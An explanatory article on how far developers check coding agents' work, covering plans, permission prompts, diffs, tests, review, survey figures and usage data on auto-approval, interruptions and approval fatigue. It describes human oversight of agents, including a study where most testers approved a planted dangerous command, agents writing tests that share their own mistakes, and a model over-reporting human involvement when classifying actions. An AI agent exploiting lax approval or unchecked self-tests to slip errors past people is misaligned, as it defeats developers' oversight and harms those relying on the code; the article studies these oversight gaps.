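# How much developers verify the work of coding agents

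## What counts as verifying a coding agent's work?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits the program's files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The developer who assigns the task may write none of the code but is still responsible for it, and someone has to find out whether it is right before other people depend on it. Verification, or checking, means reading the code, running it, testing it, or doing anything else that could reveal a mistake.

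Code completion tools, an older kind of assistant, suggest the next lines while a developer types. The developer leads the work and accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion as it appears, so they take a first look at the code as they write it. An agent takes a higher-level goal, plans the changes itself and revises them until it has a result to hand back, and the developer can then read all of the code or none of it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee who said of Codex and similar tools that "you ask it one shot and it does it." The paper describes this change as a redistribution of work between developers and machines as well as a gain in what the machines can generate.

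### One change, from request to release

Suppose a music school has a billing program that adds up what each student owes for the month. The program keeps a separate entry for each lesson charge and each refund, and it marks a charge as cancelled if the lesson never took place. A developer asks an agent to make the monthly totals handle refunds. The agent mistakenly leaves refunds out of the sum, as it would cancellations, instead of subtracting them. A student who paid $40 and got $40 back still has a total of $40, when it should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the same mistake in one of their laboratory tasks, and it is a useful example because it doesn't make the program crash.

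The developer's earliest chance to catch the mistake is the plan, which many agents can set out before they touch any files. Here it might read "exclude cancelled and refunded items from the total." That would be right if the program recorded a refund by re-marking the original charge, but this program gives the refund its own entry, so leaving it out leaves the original charge in the total. A developer reading the plan can see how the agent has interpreted the request and which files it intends to change, but the assumption about how refunds are recorded is much harder to spot, and the finished code may not follow the plan. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them, describes a common pattern in which an agent starts to implement without working out the unstated constraints, the user rejects the result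 and explains more, and new misunderstandings appear. Asking how the program stores refunds would take little effort at this stage, since there is no code to redo yet.

The agent then opens files, edits them and runs commands. Depending on its settings, it may stop for a permission prompt, a yes-or-no request to the developer before it runs a command, reads a file or uses the network. The developer's answer is an action approval. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent proceeds without asking each time. A permission prompt shows the proposed action, so the developer can judge whether it is safe to, say, install a package or delete a folder. It doesn't show whether the code subtracts refunds from the total, so a developer could consider forty prompts carefully and still learn nothing about the billing rule.

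Watching the edits as the agent makes them reveals more, though in fragments and out of order. Wang and colleagues would like agents to stop at more meaningful "control points", where the work could go in different directions, and ask the user to choose. Deciding whether a refund has its own entry would be a good control point. They argue that without such stops, the user can only accept or reject the work after the agent has carried out the whole plan.

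When the agent finishes, the developer can open the diff, which shows every line that the change adds or removes, including one that skips any entry marked as cancelled or refunded. Only a reader who knows how the program stores refunds can recognize that this line is a mistake, and the code that stores them is in another file, which the diff leaves out because the agent did not change it. The diff also does not show lines that the agent should have written but did not, in this case a subtraction.

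Longer changes are also harder to check, because a mistake such as the line that skips refunds may be one line among several hundred instead of one among a dozen. Wang and colleagues compared agents' changes with the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, and found that the agents' changes were consistently longer, even where success rates were high.

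The developer may prefer to look at the test results. An automated test is a program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Suppose the billing program already has a test with a $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge, and an expected total of $40. It passes both before and after the change. Another test of cancellations would also pass. A test with a charge and an equal refund would fail, but nobody has written one. A silent defect is a mistake like this one, which the available automatic checks do not reveal.

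If the agent wrote its own refund test from the same misunderstanding, that test also checks for $40, and passes. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before prompting an agent, and that tests the agent generates along with the code are not independent evidence that the code is right. The user then also has to check whether the tests match what they intended. A pass establishes that the code gives the answers the test's author expected, for the inputs the author thought of.

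In most teams the change then becomes a pull request (PR), a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it (accepts it into the shared codebase). In code review, a colleague other than the author examines the pull request. The reviewer sees the diff, a written description (which the agent may also have produced) and the test results, but often can't see the original request, the plan, or how much the developer checked before passing the work on. Review can fail if the developer and the reviewer both read the change lightly, each relying on the other to check it.

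Two measures of review recur in the research. Review coverage is the share of pull requests that at least one human other than the author has reviewed. A silent approval is a human review that approves a pull request without a written comment. Silent approvals count towards coverage, but the approval alone doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the code.

After release, the program's users end up doing some of the checking. Developers tend to hear about crashes quickly, but a plausible wrong total produces no error message and may go unnoticed until a parent compares the school's statement with a bank account. The developer can then revert the change, which restores the old code in the shared codebase but doesn't correct the bills the school has already sent.

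### Feeling that one has checked, and catching the mistake

The developer might rerun the school's sample account, ask the agent to double-check its work, and merge the change after a reassuring reply. For their experiment with 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues had to decide whether steps like these count as verification, and they separated three things that studies often treat as one.

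Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it with five-point ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is the observable actions people take to look for evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as inspecting the code, going back to the requirements, running the program on their own inputs, or questioning the agent. The experiment measured effective oversight by whether the participant found and fixed the planted mistake. The music school's developer has a lot of perceived oversight, some behavioural oversight and no effective oversight.

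The measure of effective oversight is strict, since someone who notices the mistake but fails to fix it correctly counts as having failed. It also applies only where there is a mistake to find. Elsewhere in the paper, the term has a looser meaning, which is recognizing when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. Under the looser meaning, accepting a low-stakes change without checking it can be good oversight, and Dissanayake and colleagues say explicitly that constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating.

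Wang and colleagues propose another measure, verifiability. For a human H and a coding agent C, they write it as V(H, C) = E[A(s, y)], where s is the human's verdict on a piece of work, y is the true verdict, A is a measure of agreement such as accuracy, and E is the average over many pieces of work. An advantage is that the score also falls when people reject good code. But a high score can come from a good agent as easily as from a good checker. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a developer accepts everything unread, the score is 0.8 when A is plain accuracy, even though the developer has caught no mistakes. The score therefore has to be reported with the share of actual mistakes caught.

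Research on checking uses four main methods, which can measure different kinds of oversight. In the table, "telemetry" means usage records that software collects automatically.

| Method | Perceived oversight | Behavioural oversight | Effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Yes | Only as people remember and report it | No, since people cannot report mistakes they missed |
| Telemetry | No | Yes, for actions that leave a record | Only indirectly, through reverts and later repairs |
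| Laboratory study with planted mistakes | Yes, with a questionnaire | Yes, with recording | Yes |
| Randomized trial | Yes, with a questionnaire | Yes, with recording | Only if researchers grade the work against a known answer |

Telemetry can miss the best checking, even though it looks like the most objective of these measures. A developer who reads a diff closely for ten minutes may leave almost no record, while one who keeps telling the agent "this did not work, fix this" leaves a long one. Revert counts are similarly flawed because they include only the mistakes that somebody found, so a team that never checks the agent's work may have very few.

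Laboratory researchers can directly measure whether participants catch mistakes because they plant the mistakes themselves, but the tasks are less realistic. Dissanayake and colleagues used short Python tasks and acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently from how they would in a large codebase at work. A randomized trial assigns people or tasks by chance to different conditions, such as working with or without AI tools, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tools. Laboratory studies can also use random assignment, so the two categories overlap. A trial that measures working time shows how the tools changed it, but provides little information about mistakes unless somebody also grades the code. Researchers can also use a trial to compare what developers believe about their own work with what actually happened.

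### How much work one request can cover

The refund rule is a small job, and agents now take on much larger ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. On the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Since that day, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, in which only 31 of 228 tasks take a person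 eight hours or longer. METR published an update with longer tasks in November, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, so it deserves some caution.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works unsupervised, which has to come from usage records. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. The exact horizons are also fairly uncertain, more so than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in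 either direction, while the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

For anyone checking the work, the 50% success rate matters at least as much as the length of the horizon. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. METR can tell which attempts failed because its tasks are scored automatically, but the music school has no such scorer. Running the agent again may not help much either. In METR's example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

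Real work also seems harder than the test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% on their own in March and 46% in October. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing code for the systems that run them. These are the company's own estimates, but they suggest that even at a leading developer, agents working alone still fail to finish such tasks slightly more often than they succeed.

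## How much of the finished code do developers say they check?

The most often quoted figure comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), in which 48% of respondents completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it." Committing a change records it in the project's history, which a developer normally does before opening a pull request. Sonar ran the survey online throughout October 2025 and received 1,149 responses, just over half from North America. The respondents wrote code or managed people who did, and all had used AI in their job within the past year.

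Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults, so it benefits when people worry about unchecked code. The report includes a chapter recommending the product. Sonar claims there that developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to say that AI has led to more outages, but the difference is less impressive when given as 7% of non-users against 4% of users. Sonar also recruited some respondents through its own user forum, where it thanked them in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Members of that forum may well check their code more than most developers do. Still, the report includes the wording of its main questions and the spread of answers, which is enough to see what the headline figures leave out.

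### What "always" leaves open

On a five-point scale, 48% of respondents completely agreed that they always check, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed, including 3% who completely disagreed. The 52% who didn't completely agree could range from developers who skip one small change a month to developers who never check. The headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* wrongly gave the result as nearly half of developers not checking AI-generated code, when 48% is the share who say they always check.

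The 48% is also a share of developers, so it doesn't show how much code goes unchecked. If all developers commit the same amount of AI code, and the 48% really do check everything, the unchecked share depends on how often the other 52% skip checking. It is about 5% if they skip one change in ten, 26% if they skip half, and 52% if they never check. Sonar didn't ask how often people skip, so its results are compatible with any of these. The survey also counts a developer who hands most of their work to AI the same as one who accepts an occasional suggestion. If the heaviest users check least, the unchecked share is higher than these estimates.

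The statement doesn't define "check" either. A developer who reads the whole diff and one who glances at it can both completely agree. So could the developer at the music school who reran the sample account and missed the refund mistake. But someone who commits first and runs the tests afterwards would have to disagree, even if they test everything before it reaches a colleague.

The share of developers who always check may be lower than 48%. Conscientious professionals are expected to always check, so the statement is easy to agree with, and experiments on working speed have found that developers can misjudge their own work with AI.

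A larger problem is that the question covers every kind of AI assistance, so Sonar's 48% mixes agents' finished changes with code completion suggestions, which are much easier to check. At the time of Sonar's survey, only 25% of respondents said their team or company used agents regularly, and another 39% had experimented with them. Agents have spread quickly since then. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports that 90% of them used a coding agent at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. The two samples differ, so the growth may be smaller than the comparison implies. A North Carolina State University survey of 203 agent users asked about agents more directly.

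### How much work the checking takes

Nearly all of Sonar's respondents (95%) reported spending at least some effort on reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called the effort moderate or substantial. Some of that effort goes into fixing mistakes developers have already found, since the question includes correcting. On a separate question, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than "reviewing code written by developers", 27% said it takes less, and about a third saw no difference or gave no view. The common summary that AI code is harder to review than a colleague's therefore reflects the view of the largest group, but not a majority.

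Among developers with ten years' experience or less, 40% found AI code harder to review, compared with 29% of those with at least twenty years. Sonar suggests that senior developers may use AI in a more targeted way, or may trust their own ability to catch problems. They might also find review easier because they look less closely. The survey did not test whether developers found mistakes, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

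Of the whole sample, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable." The refund mistake fits this description. Such code could also plausibly explain the extra effort, because a reviewer can reject obviously broken code in seconds but has to check plausible code line by line.

Later surveys also suggest that review is a bottleneck. In June, GitLab (2026), which sells a platform for developing and reviewing software, published a survey of 1,528 developers and technology buyers in six countries, conducted by the polling firm Harris. According to InfoQ (2026), 85% agreed that "AI has shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it," and 79% said that overall software delivery had not kept pace with coding. In JetBrains' full 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, summarized in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 58% said they needed more time to review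 what AI produced, and 42% said they needed more time to correct or rewrite it.

GitLab's 85% is probably too high, because the respondents were reacting to a ready-made statement and some of them buy software instead of writing it. Even so, it suggests that most teams still check AI code, since code can only queue up for review if somebody is reviewing it. If most teams had stopped, they would have fewer delays and more faults after release. The survey therefore suggests that review is under strain, but it doesn't show how often people respond by checking less.

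### How far developers trust the code

Sonar's other headline is that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI code to be correct. In the survey, 4% completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct." The other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed, so the figure does not mean that 96% distrust the code.

Other surveys found that almost the same share of respondents chose the highest level of trust. DORA, Google Cloud's research program on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. Only 4% said they trusted AI "a great deal," according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), even though Google sells AI coding tools and so has the opposite incentives from Sonar. In the large annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 3% of respondents in 2025 said they highly trusted the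 accuracy of AI tools (Stack Overflow, 2025).

The surveys are harder to reconcile below that level. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. In DORA's survey, 24% trusted AI a lot or a great deal, 30% trusted it a little or not at all, and the remaining 46% were in between. Somebody who finds AI code right most of the time could reasonably give any of these answers. Stack Overflow's own figures for 2025 do not quite match either, since its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%, down from 40% in earlier years.

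Among DORA's respondents, 28% relied on AI "a lot" or "a great deal" for software development, and 24% trusted it that much. Salva sees a "trust paradox" in developers' heavy use of tools they don't fully trust, but most of the paradox comes from comparing that 24% with the 65% who relied on AI at least a moderate amount.

In data from 2025, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Trust may grow with use, or people who trust the tools may use them more.

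In late April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a smaller follow-up survey on agents, with 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (2026), its post on the results, reported that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%. Of those surveyed, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. The post concludes that human review "remains the gold standard," but the questions about autopilot and unapproved changes are about control over what the agent does, not about checking the finished code.

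The full 2026 survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and collected 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries. It asked about trust under particular conditions. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, while 6.6% would trust it for important decisions. The first answer doesn't show whether developers check the work every time or are content to know that they could.

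The fall from 46% distrusting AI in 2025 to these conditional answers does not establish a trend, because Stack Overflow changed the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question on AI use also changed, from tools in the "development process" to tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work." Respondents in both years were volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own site, blog and email list. The 2025 survey had 49,009 respondents, according to ADTmag (2026), but a sample that large can still miss developers who rarely visit the site, possibly because they now take their questions to an AI instead.

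### Can developers distrust the code and still not check it?

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, quoted in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, argues that developers' skepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard." Skepticism is a safeguard only if developers go on to check the code, and Sonar's two headline figures, 96% and 48%, seem to show that many skeptical developers don't.

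The apparent contradiction is much smaller than those figures suggest. In Sonar's survey, 14% of respondents disagreed that they always check. At most 4% fully trusted AI code, so between 10% and 14% both lacked full trust and said they did not always check. If the 11% who neither agreed nor disagreed also skip some checks, the range rises to between 21% and 25%, which is still a lot of developers but far fewer than the half that the headlines suggest.

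This group is not necessarily being inconsistent, because trust is an expectation about whether the code is right, and the decision to check also depends on how much time checking takes. Let p be the chance that a change contains a mistake, q the chance that a check would find it, L the time lost if the mistake gets through, and c the time the check takes. Counting only time, the check is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than c.

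A developer at the music school might think that an agent's change has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that a 15-minute check would find half of such mistakes. If the change is to a mock-up that the developer will throw away next week, a mistake might waste 20 minutes. The check then saves 2 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. Even if the developer were certain that the mock-up contained a mistake, the check would save only 10 minutes on average. If the change is to the billing program, and a mistake would take two eight-hour days to fix, the same check saves 96 minutes on average. The developer should therefore check only the billing change, despite trusting the agent equally in both cases.

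Low stakes could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In Sonar's survey, 88% of respondents said their team or company used AI for prototypes, 73% for software for customers, and 58% for business-critical or mission-critical services. Sonar could test the explanation by comparing how often people check code on teams that use AI only for prototypes and on teams that use it for critical services. It already has the answers it needs, but its report doesn't include that comparison. The comparison still wouldn't show which changes a particular developer had left unchecked, because the question about projects covers the whole team.

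Sonar itself favors time pressure as the explanation. Okuneva, in *The AI trust gap*, a Sonar blog post, says that incomplete checking is "likely due to the fact that reviewing AI code is hard work," and cites the 38% who find it harder than reviewing a colleague's. ITPro's headline presented this difficulty as the developers' own reason for not checking, but they were answering a separate question about effort, and nobody had asked them why they skipped checks. The link could even run the other way, since people who check carefully have more chance to notice how much effort it takes. Sonar also doesn't report whether developers who found review harder checked less often than those who found it easier.

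Some developers may also leave the checking to automatic tools. Of the 799 people who answered Sonar's question about static analysis (software that examines code without running it), 57% said their company or team used it on AI-generated code. Whether this explains the gap depends on what respondents meant by "check." A developer who runs every change through an automatic scan but reads none of the code could say they always check it if they count the scan as a check, but not if they count only reading. Because the survey doesn't define the word, cross-tabulating the answers won't settle whether scanning explains the gap.

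Question wording is the explanation with the most direct support, because the published answers show part of its effect. Counting everyone who at least somewhat agreed that they always check raises Sonar's figure from 48% to 75%. A 2025 survey by Cloudsmith, a software company, which ITPro also cites, found that 67% of developers actively review code before deployment, a later stage than committing. The difference between 48% and 67% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the two companies surveyed different people. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different version of the question.

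Surveys would be more useful if they asked developers about the last piece of work an agent finished for them, including what it was for, what they did to check it before committing, and roughly how long the checking took. The answers would still depend on memory, but people can probably remember one recent change better than they can average over a year of them.

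## How closely do developers supervise an agent while it works?

While an agent works, a developer can approve its actions, read along or stop it. Surveys about finished code don't cover this supervision, but usage records cover part of it. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of Claude Code sessions. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action.

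Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that more capable models were the only cause. The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people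 returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but a single 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty median turns. Rare long turns can therefore account for a much larger share of an agent's working time than of its turns, so the median may overstate how closely developers supervise the work.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, looked at Claude Code records from outside Anthropic in spring 2026. Jellyfish sells analytics on software teams. The 99.9th percentile for turn length was 94 minutes, but some of that time was spent waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build and test process had not finished. The human was active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest ones. This difference is partly due to how activity was measured, because a turn ends when the human types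 something and silent reading isn't recorded. Still, long turns with little human activity left more code to read afterwards. They added about 11,800 lines on average, compared with about 1,000 in long turns where the human was active more than half the time.

### Watching the agent, or looking less

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring." But the same figures could appear if users had grown tired of prompts, switched them off and paid less attention, stopping the agent only when a problem was obvious.

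The reasons for interrupting give some support to each interpretation. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. About a third of interruptions therefore clearly involved somebody noticing that the agent needed correcting, whereas stopping an agent that hangs only requires noticing that nothing has happened for a while.

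A rate per turn also depends on how much the agent does in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If new users behaved like those novices and experienced users like those experts, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt 10 times per thousand actions, and experienced users who interrupted 9% of turns would interrupt 7.5 times. Experienced users would then be interrupting less per action. The comparison is loose because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their time with the tool. But it shows that the apparent increase in monitoring could disappear if interruptions were counted per action instead of per turn.

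Other factors complicate these findings, and Anthropic acknowledges some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push new users towards approving each action, so part of the rise in auto-approve may be people finding the setting they wanted. The heaviest users are also unusual. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Developers who dislike approving each step may be the ones who run that many sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell over a similar period.

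Better data could show whether developers who use auto-approve supervise the agent in a different way or just supervise it less. One useful comparison would count interruptions per action for the same developer on similar tasks, with and without auto-approve. If watching has replaced approving, interruptions should be clearly more frequent with auto-approve. Their timing would also help, because a developer who is watching should stop the agent within a few actions of its first wrong step, while one who is busy in another window will stop it much later or only find the problem at the end.

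Neither comparison would show how well developers catch an agent's mistakes, because a developer can watch attentively and still fail to recognize one. To measure this, researchers would have to insert a wrong step partway through a run with consenting participants and record how many stopped it under each setting.

People seem to supervise agents less closely on complex tasks. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but wrong assumptions are also easiest to miss on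 complex tasks.

Agents sometimes stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops, it presented a choice between approaches, which is close to the "control points" that Wang and colleagues wanted. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent that was confident refunds work like cancellations would have had no reason to ask the music school's developer about them.

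### Who decides what

The later study also estimated how much of the work developers direct. It covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Anthropic found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

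In the refund mistake, the developer made the planning decision that the monthly totals should handle refunds. Leaving refunds out of the sum instead of subtracting them was an execution decision, which the agent usually makes. A developer can therefore control the plan and never see the decision that makes the bills wrong.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, far more than most people would want to approve individually.

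Experts gave the agent more to do at a time and still got better results. Novices' sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These differences remained when the researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation group.

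That is weak evidence against the idea that giving an agent more freedom means neglecting it, because the model rated expertise and judged success from the same sessions. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the session had at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation. The music school's refund change could meet that standard. The study also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity. Much of the agent's work there runs inside automated systems, with no user in conversation.

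### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The company blames "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%. The rise may reflect a change in who was answering prompts rather than greater fatigue, because some users had moved to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions.

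Approval rates also exclude actions that users have told the agent not to ask about. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of those rules allowed any command, or any Python script, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts.

A high approval rate is what one would expect if most requests are harmless. Let d be the share of prompts that a careful developer would refuse, h the share of those that the actual developer refuses, and f the share of harmless prompts that the developer refuses by mistake. Then

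approval rate = 1 − d × h − (1 − d) × f.

Suppose 3% of prompts are dangerous and should be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses all of these and no others (h = 1, f = 0), and so approves 97% of all prompts. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts at random (h = f = 0.03) has the same approval rate but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones. Safety depends on h, which can't be measured without knowing which prompts were dangerous.

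Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic, which sees this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than permission requests. Plans may also be wrong more often than permission requests, or leave more room for differences in taste. Either way, the figure shows that users don't approve everything they are shown, and it is encouraging that they object at the stage when corrections take the least work.

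To measure more directly how often people refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

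This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own computers. They knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, and a poor human result supports that argument. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about blocking attacks. Even if developers at work refused such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

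Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. The February figures therefore describe a setup that many users no longer start with. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Those interruptions presumably include permission prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that users themselves stop the agent one-ninth as often.

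Vorwerck's article is promotional, but its interviews show how auto mode changes the way developers supervise agents. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, too many to read as they happen, and checks in on them when he needs to. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who really does approve every action carefully.

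### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Telemetry can't show whether people who approve actions loosely make up for it by reading the code afterwards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users and asked each one about both approving actions and reading the code.

The researchers, most of them at North Carolina State University, recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026. They received 492 submissions through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 91 through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Participants could earn $6 for a valid response, which attracts careless respondents and bots as well as developers. The team removed 122 submissions that were incomplete or duplicated, failed attention checks, or had other obvious problems. It then removed 251 that had taken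 less than 13 minutes and, after reading submissions individually, another seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

The final sample kept about a quarter of the LinkedIn group and most of the Prolific group. All 251 submissions that failed the time limit came from the LinkedIn group, where Wu and colleagues had set the limit after noticing two distinct clusters of completion times. This screening may have removed some honest, fast respondents. As a check, they repeated their analyses separately for each group, and the main results were in the same direction in both.

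The respondents were not a representative sample of developers, and the researchers didn't intend them to be. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code around the time of the survey, so some respondents may have described a month in which a model answered many of the permission prompts for them.

About half the respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Many of these 105 people were less careful about the agent's actions, with 61% saying they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other 97 respondents, the figure was 67%. The odds ratio between the two groups was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, where 1 would mean no difference. If the 67% is taken as fixed, that interval corresponds to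 a figure for careful reviewers between about 45% and 74%. The survey was therefore too small to tell whether people who review code carefully are considerably more careful about actions than other respondents, or slightly less.

Developers counted toward the 61% if they often approved even one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The 61% would therefore include a developer who sensibly lets an agent look up documentation without close review but examines every deletion.

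The answers also suggest that loose approval is a personal habit. If people's answers for each type of action were unrelated, about 81% would have approved at least one type loosely, even if every type had the lowest rate, 21%. In the whole sample, only 64% did, so the loose approvals must have been concentrated among the same people.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings, and access to secrets or personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It's also possible that people who like to see exactly what changed are careful in general.

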